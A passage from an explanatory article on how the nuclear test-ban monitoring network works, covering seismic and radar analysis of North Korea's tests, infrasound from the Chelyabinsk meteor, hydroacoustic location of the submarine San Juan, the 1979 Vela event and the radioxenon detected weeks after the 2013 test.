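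Small events were still occurring four years later. Between January and October 2021, the IDC found more than 20 near the known aftershocks, according to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021). Nearly all were below magnitude 3, and only two IMS stations, the arrays at Ussuriysk in Russia and Wonju in South Korea, could detect them.

Satellites also provided evidence. A radar satellite that passes over a mountain before and after a test can measure how far each patch of ground has moved. For the 2017 test, *Satellite radar observation of large surface collapses* (Baek, Jung and Kim, 2020) reports horizontal movement of up to 5.15 metres and a rise of up to 1.66 metres, with uncertainties of a few centimetres. The ground mostly moved outwards from a centre, as it would above an explosion, but landslides, collapse and compaction complicated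 the vertical pattern.

A shallow source lifts a smaller area more steeply than a deep one, so the shape of this movement indicates the source's depth. In a 2018 article in *Science*, Wang and colleagues used radar to estimate a depth of 450 metres, which they combined with seismic modelling to estimate a yield of 120 to 304 kilotons. That depth is much shallower than the 710 metres inferred from the mountain's height and the tunnel's slope. Radar located the explosion within the mountain much better than distant seismometers could, but the yield is still disputed.

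### Chemical or nuclear

After each test, the CTBTO knew the magnitude and location and had good evidence of an explosion, but it declined to call the event nuclear on that basis. It wrote on its 2017 page that the explosion "can only be classified as nuclear once corresponding airborne radioactivity is detected". De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017) likewise wrote in *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* that seismic waves showed the January 2016 event was a man-made explosion, but that its nuclear origin needed confirmation.

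Seismic data alone cannot show that a small test was nuclear, because a large enough charge of conventional explosive could imitate it. A kiloton of TNT would fit into a chamber less than nine metres on each side. A government could have dug such a chamber to fake a test like the one in 2006, and seismometers abroad would not have revealed the deception.

A claim that North Korea faked its largest test in the same way would be hard to believe. Even at the lower of the two estimates, 109 kilotons, it would have had to carry more than 100,000 tons of explosive into a mountain and fill a hall about 40 metres long, wide and high, while several countries monitored the site by satellite. It is reasonable to conclude that the 2017 bomb was nuclear, but that conclusion relies on the size of the explosion and the difficulty of faking it. Physical proof has to come from air samples, like those that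 contained radioactive xenon 55 days after the 2013 test.

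## Infrasound and hydroacoustic stations: the 2013 Chelyabinsk meteor and the 2017 loss of the submarine San Juan

The network's infrasound and hydroacoustic stations recorded little from North Korea's underground tests. No state is known to have set off a nuclear explosion in the air or at sea since China's last atmospheric test in 1980, well before the CTBTO built these stations, so engineers have had to judge them by how they record other loud events. Two of the most instructive are the meteor that exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk on 15 February 2013 and the loss of the Argentine submarine San Juan, with 44 people aboard, on 15 November 2017.

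### How low sound crosses continents

Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. Its speed in metres a second is roughly

c = 20 √T

where T is the temperature in kelvins. That gives about 340 metres a second at the ground and just under 300 at the cold level where airliners fly. Higher up, ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the air again, and at 50 kilometres the speed is back to around 330.

A sound wave bends towards slower air. One that climbs from the ground at a shallow angle first curves upwards, then bends back down in the warmer air above. It reaches the ground again only if the speed of sound at that height, plus any wind blowing in the wave's direction, is greater than the speed at the surface. At 50 kilometres the temperature alone isn't quite enough, so the sound's return depends on the wind. At middle latitudes the winds at that height blow eastwards in winter and westwards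 in summer, so a station may record an explosion well in January and poorly in July. Above about 110 kilometres the air is hot enough to return sound in any season, but it is so thin that it absorbs much of the energy.

Low-frequency sound travels farthest because absorption rises with roughly the square of the frequency. Air absorbs a wave with a period of ten seconds about a hundredth as strongly as one with a period of one second.

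An infrasound array finds direction from the delays between its sensors, as the hydrophones off Diego Garcia do. The difficulty is to separate real waves from gusts of wind. The software compares the recordings from three sensors at a time and measures the delay between each pair. If one wave crossed all three, the delays around the triangle must cancel:

t₁₂ + t₂₃ + t₃₁ = 0

Unrelated gusts rarely meet this condition, so the software discards most of them. The remaining signals give a bearing, and the source lies roughly where the bearings from two stations cross. A side wind can push the wave off course, and a two-degree error shifts the bearing line by about 170 kilometres at a distance of 5,000 kilometres.

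### The Chelyabinsk meteor

The meteor was the most energetic event the infrasound network had recorded, equivalent to 500 kilotons of TNT, according to Pilger, Ceranna and colleagues (2015) in *Capability of the CTBT infrasound stations detecting the 2013 Russian fireball*. Twenty of the 42 stations then operating detected it. The CTBTO (2013) reported three days after the event that the farthest of these was in Antarctica, 15,000 kilometres away. The sound, travelling at about 300 metres a second, took about 14 hours to get there.

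The conference abstract *2013 Russian Fireball Largest Ever Detected by CTBTO Infrasound Sensors* (2013) reports that infrasound from the meteor travelled about 45,000 kilometres, and that this was the first time the network had recorded a wave that had circled the globe. The Earth's circumference is 40,000 kilometres, so that distance would fit a wave that passed a station about 5,000 kilometres from the meteor, then reached it again almost a day and a half later.

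More than half the infrasound stations missed the Chelyabinsk explosion, which was over thirty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. A meteor is a special case because it releases its energy along a track and sends most of the sound out sideways, so a station in line with the track receives less. Local wind can also drown out a signal at one station while another at the same distance records it clearly, and nights tend to be quieter than days.

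To estimate the energy, analysts prefer the period of the wave to its strength. Winds along the way can make a signal several times stronger or weaker, but they change its period much less. A bigger explosion pushes aside more air and takes longer to do it, so its wave has a longer period. The US Air Force worked out the relation from atmospheric nuclear tests of known yield. For large explosions it is

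log₁₀(E/2) = 4.14 log₁₀ P − 3.61

where E is the energy in kilotons and P the period, in seconds, of the strongest part of the wave. An energy of 500 kilotons corresponds to a period of about 28 seconds. The formula magnifies errors: a period of 25 seconds would give 300 kilotons, and one of 32 seconds about 840. Analysts therefore average the periods from many stations.

A one-kiloton explosion is closer to what a new nuclear state might try, and the small-yield version of the formula gives it a period of around five seconds. Ocean waves constantly produce infrasound with about the same period. A small test in the air is thus harder to detect than Chelyabinsk, both because its signal is weaker and because the ocean noise can mask it.

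The period of an infrasound signal does not show whether the explosion was nuclear. A 500-kiloton bomb would have produced a signal with a similar period to the Chelyabinsk meteor's, and investigators needed videos, satellite observations and fragments on the ground to establish what had happened.

### The ocean's sound channel

The SOFAR channel exists because sound in seawater speeds up with temperature and pressure. From the surface down to about a kilometre, the water gets colder and sound slows. Below that, the temperature hardly changes but the pressure keeps rising, so sound speeds up again. Sound is therefore slowest at about that depth, and waves bend back towards this layer from above and below. Those that set out at a shallow angle travel along it without touching the surface or the seabed, where they would lose energy. Near Antarctica the surface water is already cold, so the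 channel is much shallower.

Confinement also makes the sound weaken more slowly. When sound spreads in every direction, its intensity falls in inverse proportion to the square of the distance. Sound in the channel can spread only sideways, so its intensity falls in inverse proportion to the distance. A sound that spreads freely for the first five kilometres and then only sideways will be 1,200 times as intense at 6,000 kilometres as one that spreads freely all the way. Hydrophones off Chile have recorded 34-kilogram charges that went off near Japan, 16,300 kilometres away.

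Sound travels so far in the channel that the CTBTO needs only eleven hydroacoustic stations. Six use hydrophones, and the other five use seismometers on islands or coasts to record the tremor a sound wave makes when it strikes the shore.

### Finding the San Juan

The San Juan left Ushuaia, at the southern tip of Argentina, on 8 November 2017 for its base at Mar del Plata. It last made contact at about 10:30 UTC on 15 November. At 14:58 a short, sharp sound reached the hydrophones at Ascension Island, in the middle of the Atlantic, and at about 15:20 a more drawn-out version reached the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean. Ascension is about 6,050 kilometres from where the sound began. At 1.48 kilometres a second, the sound took 68 minutes to get there, so it began at about 13:50.

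Nobody noticed the signals at the time. The CTBTO's automatic software is designed to find nuclear explosions with few false alarms, and it did not combine the two signals into an event. On 20 November, during the search for the submarine, staff began checking the recordings from 15 to 21 November for sounds whose bearings pointed towards its route. They found the two signals, and the bearings from Ascension and Crozet crossed near the submarine's last known position.

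*Submarine Rescue Forensics*, published by the maritime security think tank CIMSEC, criticises the CTBTO for not telling Argentina about the signal until 22 November. An earlier report probably could not have saved the crew, but it could have told searchers where to look a week sooner. The delay also matters for the network's main task of detecting nuclear tests. The hydrophones recorded the event clearly, but the software did not flag it because it did not resemble the signals the software was programmed to find.

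A fainter signal had reached Crozet 1,234 seconds before the main one, from a bearing almost 16 degrees farther south. It seems to have travelled part of the way through Antarctic sea ice, where sound moves more than twice as fast as in water. An analyst who mistook its bearing for that of the direct path would have drawn a line that missed the submarine by about 1,600 kilometres.

Data from two hydrophone stations gave an area of 33,659 square kilometres, larger than Belgium, with a 90 per cent chance of containing the source. Analysts then added data from Tornquist, an Argentine seismic station outside the treaty network, where the sound had caused a faint tremor. This reduced the area to 748 square kilometres but barely changed the best estimate of the position.

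Argentina's navy tested the method on 1 December. An aircraft dropped a depth charge equivalent to about 102 kilograms of TNT north-east of the submarine's last known position, and both hydrophone stations recorded it from more than 6,000 kilometres away. The CTBTO's analysts estimated a location 39 kilometres from the announced drop point. Their uncertainty area was large, at 37,212 square kilometres, because no seismic station had detected the charge.

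The depth charge also helped with the question of what the November sound was. An underwater explosion makes a bubble of hot gas, which expands too far, collapses under the pressure of the water and rebounds with a second pulse. For a charge of W kilograms at a depth of d metres, the delay in seconds before that pulse is about

T = 2.11 W^(1/3) / (d + 10.1)^(5/6)

For 102 kilograms at 30 metres, the formula predicts a delay T of 0.45 seconds between the two pulses. The pulses overlap in a long, smeared recording, but the echo leaves regular ripples in the signal's spectrum, spaced 1/T apart. Analysts measured this spacing and recovered a delay of 0.45 to 0.46 seconds at both stations.

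The sound of 15 November also had an echo, after 0.33 to 0.34 seconds. The delay was slightly shorter at Crozet than at Ascension, but the bubble from an explosion should pulse at the same interval in every direction, so the collapse of a hull fits better than an explosion. The analysts could not determine how strong the source was because nobody knew its depth. In their model, moving the source from a depth of 50 metres to 300 changed the loss on the way to Ascension by about 15 decibels, a factor of about thirty in energy.

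Searchers found the wreck a year later, on the night of 16 November 2018, about 900 metres down and less than 20 kilometres from the location the CTBTO had estimated.

### The flash of September 1979

Naval hydrophones had recorded a far more contentious sound 38 years earlier. At 00:53 UTC on 22 September 1979, an ageing American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash of light, which is characteristic of a nuclear explosion in the air. The shock wave from such an explosion heats the surrounding air until it is opaque, briefly hiding the fireball, and the light reappears as the shock wave thins. The satellite's sensors covered half the planet and could not locate the source. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, but neither has acknowledged a test.

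Burr and Cohen (2016) recount in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* that a CIA-convened panel found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. A White House panel led by Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT, disagreed. Frank Press, the president's science adviser, summarized its findings in the June 1980 memorandum *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*. He wrote that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", though the panel could not rule one out. The panel thought the signal was more likely sunlight glinting off debris from a small meteoroid that had struck the satellite. It cited differences between this signal and those of known tests, and the lack of convincing evidence from other sensors.

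The US Naval Research Laboratory thought it had such evidence. Its research director, Alan Berman, set out the case in a letter of December 1980. *Vela Incident was proved to be marine nuclear explosions* (Shibuya, 2017) goes through the letter point by point. Three hydrophones near Ascension had recorded a strong pulse at 02:43 UTC, about 25 decibels above the noise. The delays between them gave a bearing of 198 degrees, give or take 10, roughly south-south-west. The pulse had spread out in time as much as a pulse that had travelled about 10,000 kilometres. Sound takes an hour and 51 minutes to travel that far, so it would have started at 00:52, within about a minute of the flash.

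The match is less exact than it looks, because an error of 10 per cent in the distance would shift the starting time by 11 minutes. The bearing is also a problem, because the laboratory placed the explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, a South African territory south-east of Ascension and only about 6,600 kilometres away. Sound from there could have arrived from the south-south-west only after bouncing off something, such as the Antarctic continental shelf. In *The VELA Incident* (2019), a statement written four decades later, Berman recalled that Ruina found this idea preposterous.

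The San Juan recordings from 2017 show that underwater echoes can be detected at Ascension. Within 15 minutes of the first pulse, ten more arrived from other directions. Analysts traced them to reflections off South America, islands and underwater mountains, and their travel times matched those routes. This removes one reason for dismissing the idea that the 1979 pulse was an echo, though it doesn't prove that it was.

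The strength of the pulse is also plausible. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, note that an explosion above the water puts orders of magnitude less sound energy into the sea than one below. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019), Richard Garwin, a weapons physicist who sat on Ruina's panel, cites simulations in which a burst right at the surface sends about 1.5 per cent of its energy down into the water. For the laboratory's estimated yield of two kilotons, that would still be 30 tons, about 300 times the energy of the 2017 depth charge.

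Another of the panel's objections is harder to answer. The panel counted 176 signals above the background in 156 hours of recordings. If such signals come at random, there is roughly a 30 per cent chance of at least one in any given 20 minutes. The laboratory replied that it had searched the 30 days before and after and found no other pulse that met all its criteria for strength, length and frequency on all three hydrophones. The two groups may have been talking about different stations or different arrivals. Nobody outside can check, because the recordings and the laboratory's 300-page report were kept secret. The panel had finished its main report before the laboratory's was ready.

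Memory is an unreliable source. Berman wrote in 2019 that many widely separated sensors had detected the sound, but a State Department memorandum from June 1980, Martin's *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979*, names only Ascension and Argentia in Newfoundland. Berman also remembered that the flash came exactly ten minutes before sunrise on the islands' highest peak, the usual time for an American or Soviet test, and called this a "smoking gun". Sunrise there was more than two hours after the flash.

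De Geer and Wright (2018), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, revived the case that the incident was a nuclear test. They combined the sound evidence with evidence of radioactive iodine-131 in the thyroids of Australian sheep, which had grazed where fallout from the southern Indian Ocean could have landed. The iodine signal was weak. Three scientists who examined it in 1980 first put it at six, five and one standard deviations above the background, and later agreed on 3.1.

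Experts still disagree about whether the 1979 VELA event was a nuclear test. In *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr report on a 2019 meeting of former officials and scientists. Many participants believed it was a test, probably Israeli, but the panel member Richard Muller put the likelihood "as close to zero as it gets". Garwin still thought odds of four to one against a test were reasonable, but added that the details of the underwater signals could be definitive. The evidence for a test seems stronger than the panel allowed, though outsiders could not examine the best of it. When Cohen and Burr wrote, the Navy had found the laboratory's report and begun reviewing it for release.

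An explosion at the same place today would be about 1,100 kilometres from the Crozet hydrophones, and every signatory could analyse the recordings.

### Broken cables and a station in Antarctica

The Crozet station had been working for less than a year when the San Juan sank. *Re-establishment of the IMS Hydroacoustic Station HA04, Crozet Islands, France* (Haralabus, Stanley and colleagues, 2017) describes its construction as a 17-year saga that ended on 29 December 2016. If construction had taken another year, the CTBTO would have had only one clear bearing, from Ascension, and would have needed echoes or seismometers outside the network to work out the distance.

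Because there are so few stations, a single fault can cause a large loss of coverage. Hydrophone stations generally have a group of three hydrophones on each side of an island, because the island blocks sound from the far side. Each group needs all three to determine the direction a sound came from. In 2017, electronic noise in one hydrophone made the whole southern group at Ascension unusable for the San Juan analysis.

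The outage at Diego Garcia, station HA08, lasted far longer. The cable to its northern group had broken about 190 kilometres from the shore, according to CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic Station HA08, Diego Garcia, BIOT/Chagos Archipelago, UK*. The southern group kept working, but the northern one sent no data for 12 years until the 2026 repair, nearly half the time since its installation in 2000. During that time, the network had weaker coverage of the ocean north of the island and one fewer bearing for locating events there.

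Some infrasound stations are almost as hard to reach as the seabed cables of hydroacoustic stations. The last American infrasound station, at Palmer Station in Antarctica, was certified in October 2026. To build it, a team from the University of Alaska Fairbanks shipped about eight tons of equipment through the Falkland Islands and crossed the Drake Passage in a 77-foot sailing boat. Nearly half the weight was batteries. Bringing in fuel would have been too difficult, so the station runs on solar power and uses half as much electricity as others in the network. The team installed it in 20 days, after several years of preparation.

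## The radioactive xenon detected 55 days after the February 2013 test

North Korea set off its third declared nuclear test at 02:57:51 UTC on 12 February 2013. Member states received the first automatic data just over an hour later and the analysts' bulletin the next day. By 15 February the CTBTO had located the explosion to within about eight kilometres, but only radioactive gas could confirm that it was nuclear.

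For weeks after the test, monitoring stations detected no radioactive xenon from it. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), which runs Japan's radionuclide stations, found no significant trace of a test in three weeks of data from stations in and around the region, according to its paper *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*. On 12 March the CTBTO reported that it had found none either, and its spokeswoman, Annika Thunborg, called a detection so late "very unlikely", according to The Jerusalem Post's *No smoking gun from last month's North Korea nuclear test*. Her view was reasonable, because Xe-133, the most abundant of the xenon isotopes that the network looks for, has a half-life of about five days, and only about 2.5 per cent of it is left after four weeks.

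Between 7 and 9 April, three samples in a row at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, contained unusual amounts of both Xe-133 and Xe-131m. Two samples taken on 12 and 13 April at Ussuriysk, in the Russian Far East, also contained both isotopes. The CTBTO (2013) announced the detections on 23 April. It said the gas came from nuclear fission more than 50 days earlier, which fitted a test 55 days before the Takasaki samples, and that the test site was a possible source. One of its experts, Mika Nikkinen, added that staff were still ruling out other sources, such as a reactor. In a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Possible North Korea Nuke Test Emissions Identified* (2013), the CTBTO admitted that it had not expected to find anything so late.

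JAEA published the Takasaki measurements in millibecquerels per cubic metre of air (mBq/m³). A becquerel is one radioactive decay a second, so a millibecquerel is one decay about every 17 minutes.

| Twelve-hour sample began (UTC) | Xe-133 | Xe-131m | Xe-131m / Xe-133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April, 18:54 | 2.0 ± 0.12 | 0.26 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.05 |
| 8 April, 06:54 | 2.9 ± 0.14 | 0.60 ± 0.11 | 0.21 ± 0.04 |
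| 8 April, 18:54 | 1.8 ± 0.12 | 0.37 ± 0.09 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |
| 9 April, 06:54 | 0.70 ± 0.08 | not detected | – |

The highest Xe-133 reading corresponds to about 1,900 atoms per cubic metre of air. It was roughly a hundred-thousandth of the highest level at Takasaki just after the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011, according to Japan's national CTBT secretariat in *高崎IMS希ガス観測所における通常濃度を超える放射性キセノンの検出* (2013).

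### Why xenon gets out

The cooling rock traps most fission products but not xenon. Iodine stays mobile longer than most, but it reacts with rock and water and largely remains underground. Xenon that reaches the open air does not settle on the ground or wash out in rain.

Xenon's four monitored isotopes also decay slowly enough to reach a distant station but too quickly to build up in the atmosphere from year to year. The half-lives below come from *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2018). The last column shows how much of each isotope remains after 55 days.

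| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|
| Xe-131m | 11.84 days | 1 part in 25 |
| Xe-133 | 5.25 days | 1 part in about 1,400 |
| Xe-133m | 2.20 days | 1 part in about 34 million |
| Xe-135 | 9.14 hours | nothing |

A ten-kiloton bomb makes roughly 10²³ atoms of Xe-135, all of which decay within about a month. By April 2013, the network could detect at most Xe-131m and Xe-133.

Xenon from an underground test must pass through hundreds of metres of rock to reach the air. At first, the heat of the explosion boils water in the rock and drives hot gas upwards. Later, the weather moves the gas by changing the air pressure. When the pressure falls, gas rises through cracks in the rock. When the pressure increases, it pushes the gas back down, but by then some xenon has soaked into the pores beside the cracks and stays there, so it starts from a higher point the next time the pressure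 falls. This process is called barometric pumping.

Carrigan, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions*, tested these processes at the site of an American bomb detonated 600 metres under Nevada in 1989. The roof of the bomb's cavity had collapsed, forming a column of rubble known as a chimney. In 2012 the researchers pumped air and a tracer gas into the chimney for ten days. This raised the pressure by about 40 millibars, only 10 to 20 per cent of the increase they would expect from a bomb's heat, but the tracer still reached the surface in less than two days. Barometric pumping alone would have taken months, according to their model, though changes in air pressure did make the tracer's concentration at the surface vary almost a hundredfold.

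In their simulations of real bombs at this site, xenon emerged within two days of a one-kiloton explosion and within half a day of a ten-kiloton one. Nevada's volcanic rock has deep vertical cracks, and the granite of Punggye-ri may be much tighter, but a delay of seven weeks still needs an explanation. Many tests never leak measurably. *Detection of nuclear testing from surface concentration measurements* (Kurzeja, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that about half of the Soviet Union's underground tests released detectable noble gas.

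### Counting the atoms

A xenon station draws in air for 12 or 24 hours, removes the water and carbon dioxide, and separates the xenon from the remaining gases. The purified sample then goes into a small cell surrounded by radiation detectors.

The equipment at Takasaki and Ussuriysk identifies each isotope by the pair of particles it gives off. When Xe-133 decays, it emits an electron and often a gamma ray with an energy of 81 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Xe-131m usually emits an electron of 129 keV, often with an X-ray of about 30 keV. The station counts a decay only when one detector registers the electron and another registers the gamma ray or X-ray at the same time. Stray radiation seldom triggers both detectors at once, so this removes most of the background. The network's systems can detect Xe-133 at concentrations down to about 0.1 mBq/m³, according to *Innovative concept for a major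 breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection* (Le Petit, Cagniant and colleagues, 2013).

Xe-131m is harder to measure than Xe-133. The plastic that detects the electrons in these systems has an energy resolution of only about 30 per cent, so it cannot cleanly separate the 129 keV electrons of Xe-131m from the 199 keV electrons of Xe-133m. Some decays of Xe-133 and Xe-135 fall in the same range, and software has to subtract them. The Takasaki samples also contained much less Xe-131m than Xe-133. In the three samples that contained both isotopes, the errors are therefore 5 to 7 per cent for Xe-133 but 18 to 35 per cent for Xe-131m. The CTBTO's analysis of the second sample gave 3.05 mBq/m³ of Xe-133 and 0.73 mBq/m³ of Xe-131m, a ratio of 0.24, compared with JAEA's 0.21.

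Shorter sampling times help because a passing plume may last only a few hours, and a long sample dilutes it with clean air. Le Petit and colleagues simulated a one-hour release from the North Korean site using the actual winds of March 2012. At Takasaki, samples shorter than 12 hours gave a signal up to three times as strong as 24-hour samples did. The French systems in the network take 24-hour samples, and the researchers were developing a more sensitive detector that would allow eight-hour samples.

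### Xenon from reactors and hospitals

JAEA's records show that Takasaki often detects Xe-133 and had measured similar concentrations before. In their work on the January 2016 test, De Meutter and colleagues give figures for 2015, when North Korea held no tests. The median at Takasaki that year was 0.151 mBq/m³, and 95 per cent of readings were below 0.547 mBq/m³. The concentration rose above 1 mBq/m³ six times, and no one could link any of these episodes to North Korea. The strongest sample of April 2013 had about 19 times the 2015 median, but a high reading of Xe-133 alone would not have been very informative, because the station has several such episodes a year.

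Power reactors leak a little radioactive xenon almost continuously, 10⁷ to 10¹¹ becquerels a day per reactor, according to *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes*. Factories that make radioactive materials for medicine release more, in short bursts that have sometimes reached 10¹⁵ becquerels within hours. Saey, Ringbom and colleagues (2013) confirmed with measurements in five countries that a few of these factories account for much of the world's xenon background.

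Medical isotope factories are a particular problem because their xenon resembles a bomb's. In a power reactor, fuel stays in place for years, so short-lived and long-lived isotopes reach a steady balance. A factory irradiates uranium for only a few days and then dissolves it, which frees the xenon. *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution* explains that if the factory vents this gas promptly, the isotopes are in similar proportions to those from an explosion. *Will ³⁷Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020) describes some of these signals as indistinguishable from those of explosions. It suggests considering whether to monitor argon-37 as well, though nobody routinely measures how much of it nuclear plants release.

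The 2013 samples stood out because of their Xe-131m. All three exceeded 0.21 mBq/m³, the top of Takasaki's normal range for that isotope over the previous 15 months. JAEA had almost never seen both isotopes above their normal ranges at the same time.

Still, Xe-131m also has civilian sources, because it forms when iodine-131 decays and hospitals use iodine-131 to treat thyroid disease. Saey and colleagues showed that such sources exist independently of Xe-133 and could distort the signature of an explosion. Fresh Xe-133 from a factory could in principle mix with Xe-131m from another source and look like old gas from a bomb. At Takasaki, however, both isotopes rose and fell together over a day and a half, which two unrelated plumes would do only by coincidence.

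JAEA has since added temporary xenon stations at Horonobe and Mutsu in northern Japan, which began measuring in 2018. JAEA reports that they too detect Xe-133 frequently.

### Working out the age of the gas

Because Xe-133 decays faster than Xe-131m, the ratio of Xe-131m to Xe-133 rises as the gas ages. If nothing is producing more of either, the ratio R after t days is

R(t) = R₀ · 2^(t/T), where 1/T = 1/5.25 − 1/11.84

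This gives T ≈ 9.4 days, the time the ratio takes to double. An analyst who knew the starting ratio R₀ could work out the age from a single sample. An error of 19 per cent in the ratio, as in JAEA's best sample, would shift the calculated age by only two or three days.

The starting ratio is hard to determine because a bomb makes very little of either isotope directly. Nearly all the Xe-133 comes from iodine-133, which has a half-life of 21 hours, so almost all of it has formed within a week. Xe-131m comes from about one in ninety decays of iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days, so it keeps forming for more than a month, but only where the iodine is. If xenon escapes into a tunnel and leaves the iodine behind in the cavity, the escaped gas gains no more Xe-131m, and its ratio follows the simple formula from then on.

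The effect is large. A rough calculation for uranium-235 gives these ratios 55 days after an explosion, depending on when the xenon left the iodine.

| Xenon separated from iodine | Ratio at 55 days |
|---|---|
| After 2 days | 0.03 |
| After 10 days | 0.08 |
| After 20 days | 0.15 |
| After 30 days | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.27 |

The Takasaki ratios of 0.13 to 0.21 would fit an explosion on 12 February if the xenon had separated from the iodine about three or four weeks later. They would fit other dates if the separation had happened at another time or not at all. For example, a ratio of 0.21 would mean an age of 52 days if the xenon and iodine had stayed together throughout, but about 67 days if they had separated after ten days.

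Gas from the cavity can cause the opposite error and look older than it is. If the bomb's heat flushes out the early xenon but leaves the iodine behind, the remaining iodine-131 keeps producing Xe-131m, but there is hardly any iodine-133 left to replace the lost Xe-133. The ratio of Xe-131m to Xe-133 then rises faster than it would in a sealed cavity. Carrigan and colleagues point out that the standard decay calculation, which assumes that everything stays mixed, does not hold for a leaking cavity. In the first ten days after a test, ignoring the leak could lead analysts to mistake a bomb's xenon for xenon from a medical isotope factory.

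The CTBTO's estimate of "more than 50 days" was consistent with the test on 12 February, but the xenon alone could not have identified that date. The isotope ratio also doesn't show what kind of fission took place. Xenon from a reactor that had shut down some weeks earlier would have a similar ratio, so Nikkinen's team still had to look for such a reactor.

The same uncertainty prevented analysts from identifying the bomb's material. North Korea had probably used plutonium in its first two tests, and governments badly wanted to know if it had switched to highly enriched uranium, which it could produce in plants that are easier to hide. The two materials yield slightly different proportions of iodine-131 and iodine-133. By the same rough calculation, plutonium would make the xenon ratio around 16 per cent higher than uranium would, about the same effect as two days of ageing. Nobody knew the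 gas's history to within even two weeks. Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* that the ratios contained no information about the material. An early and strong detection, with the short-lived isotopes still present, would have given analysts more information.

According to Kurzeja and colleagues, the ratio in the Russian samples from Ussuriysk was about eight times that at Takasaki, far more than measurement error could explain. The ratio would take three doublings, or 28 days, to rise eightfold, but the samples were only about five days apart, long enough for it to rise about 1.4 times. The two stations therefore could not have sampled the same batch of gas at different ages.

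Ringbom and colleagues therefore inferred more than one release. They estimated that each contained about 0.7 trillion becquerels of Xe-131m (about a fifth of a milligram), or 1 to 10 per cent of all the xenon from a ten-kiloton explosion. The range is wide because the total left after seven weeks depends on how much had already separated or leaked. A sealed cavity from a ten-kiloton explosion would still hold roughly 34 trillion becquerels of Xe-131m after 55 days, and each release would be about 2 per cent of that.

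### Following the wind backwards

Atmospheric transport modelling starts from the weather. For each air sample, De Meutter and colleagues had a computer release a large number of imaginary particles at the station and run the winds in reverse. The result shows how strongly a release at any place and time would have affected that sample. With y for the list of measured concentrations and x for the unknown releases, the relation is

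y = Mx + ε

where M contains the sensitivities from the backward runs and ε the errors. The researchers divided the region into boxes half a degree wide and treated each box in turn as the only source. For every box, the computer searched for the releases between 20 March and 15 April, in two-day steps, that would best reproduce the measurements. Boxes with a small remaining mismatch are the likely sources.

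The 57 observations came from four stations, Takasaki, Ussuriysk, Beijing and Ulaanbaatar. Many contained little or no xenon, but these also help locate the source, because a suspected source becomes less likely if the wind blew from it to a station that found nothing. Hofman, Seibert and Philipp (2014), in *Inverse modeling of April 2013 radioxenon detections*, also expected such non-detections to narrow down the location considerably. A simpler method, which only looks for places where the pattern of wind exposure correlates with the measurements, did badly in comparison. It marked several areas in East Asia and a band from the Middle East to North America as possible sources.

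The full calculation left two areas. One was around the test site and the other near the border between China and Mongolia.

Weather data contain errors, and a small error in the wind can shift a plume's calculated position a long way in two days, so De Meutter and colleagues repeated the work with 51 equally plausible versions of the weather. They called a box a likely source if it was among the best-fitting 1 per cent of the 13,680 boxes in at least 95 per cent of the versions. The border area had been a likely source under the single best weather record, but its status became very uncertain across all 51 versions.

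How the two areas ranked also depended on what the researchers assumed about civilian xenon. One of their measures of mismatch compares logarithms:

mismatch = exp( (1/n) Σ [ln(observed + α) − ln(calculated + α)]² )

Here n is the number of samples, and α is a small concentration that the researchers choose to control how much the faint samples count. For example, the model might give 0.05 mBq/m³ for a faint sample that the station measured at 0.2, perhaps because of a distant factory, and 1.5 for a strong sample measured at 3. With α = 0.01, the faint sample adds more than three times as much to the sum as the strong one. With α = 1, the strong sample adds about twelve times as much as the faint one.

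The border area came out as the most likely source with α = 0.01, and the test site did with α = 1. The researchers thought the right value was probably between 0.1 and 1, given what the instruments can detect and how much civilian xenon is usual. That seems sensible, since 0.01 is a tenth of the detection limit, and a model that has to match such small differences mostly fits noise and civilian xenon.

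Two other checks also favoured the test site. When the researchers set nearly all the low Xe-133 readings to zero, the border area became less likely and the North Korean area shrank towards Punggye-ri. When they used Xe-131m, which has fewer civilian sources, the test site was the most likely origin. They also repeated the Xe-133 calculation 500 times, each time with a random three quarters of the observations. The two areas persisted, except in runs that left out the three strongest samples.

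These checks assume that one source produced all five unusual samples, which the wind analysis cannot prove. Ringbom and colleagues had also considered northern China, but thought it improbable because they knew of no xenon source there. Another team proposed testing, as possible sources, only places where seismometers had recorded an event. This would narrow the search a good deal, but the xenon would no longer be an independent check on the seismic evidence.

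Kurzeja and colleagues tried to estimate how likely it was that the xenon detected at Ussuriysk came from the test site at Punggye-ri. They simulated how xenon levels at the station would rise and fall as a plume from the site passed, and compared the results with the measurements. For the detection on 12 and 13 April, they put the probability at 44 per cent using Xe-133 alone, 58 per cent using Xe-131m alone, and 96 per cent using both. When they left out the strength of the signal, the figure for both isotopes fell to 72 per cent. The exact percentages mean little, because the method treats similarity scores as probabilities and assumes that every candidate source was equally likely to begin with. The improvement from using two isotopes is more believable, and it fits the rest of the evidence.

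### What could have held the gas back

Assuming the gas came from Punggye-ri, De Meutter and colleagues found a sharp release around 6 and 7 April, which may have begun a few days earlier. Something seems to have let the gas out rather suddenly, seven weeks after the test.

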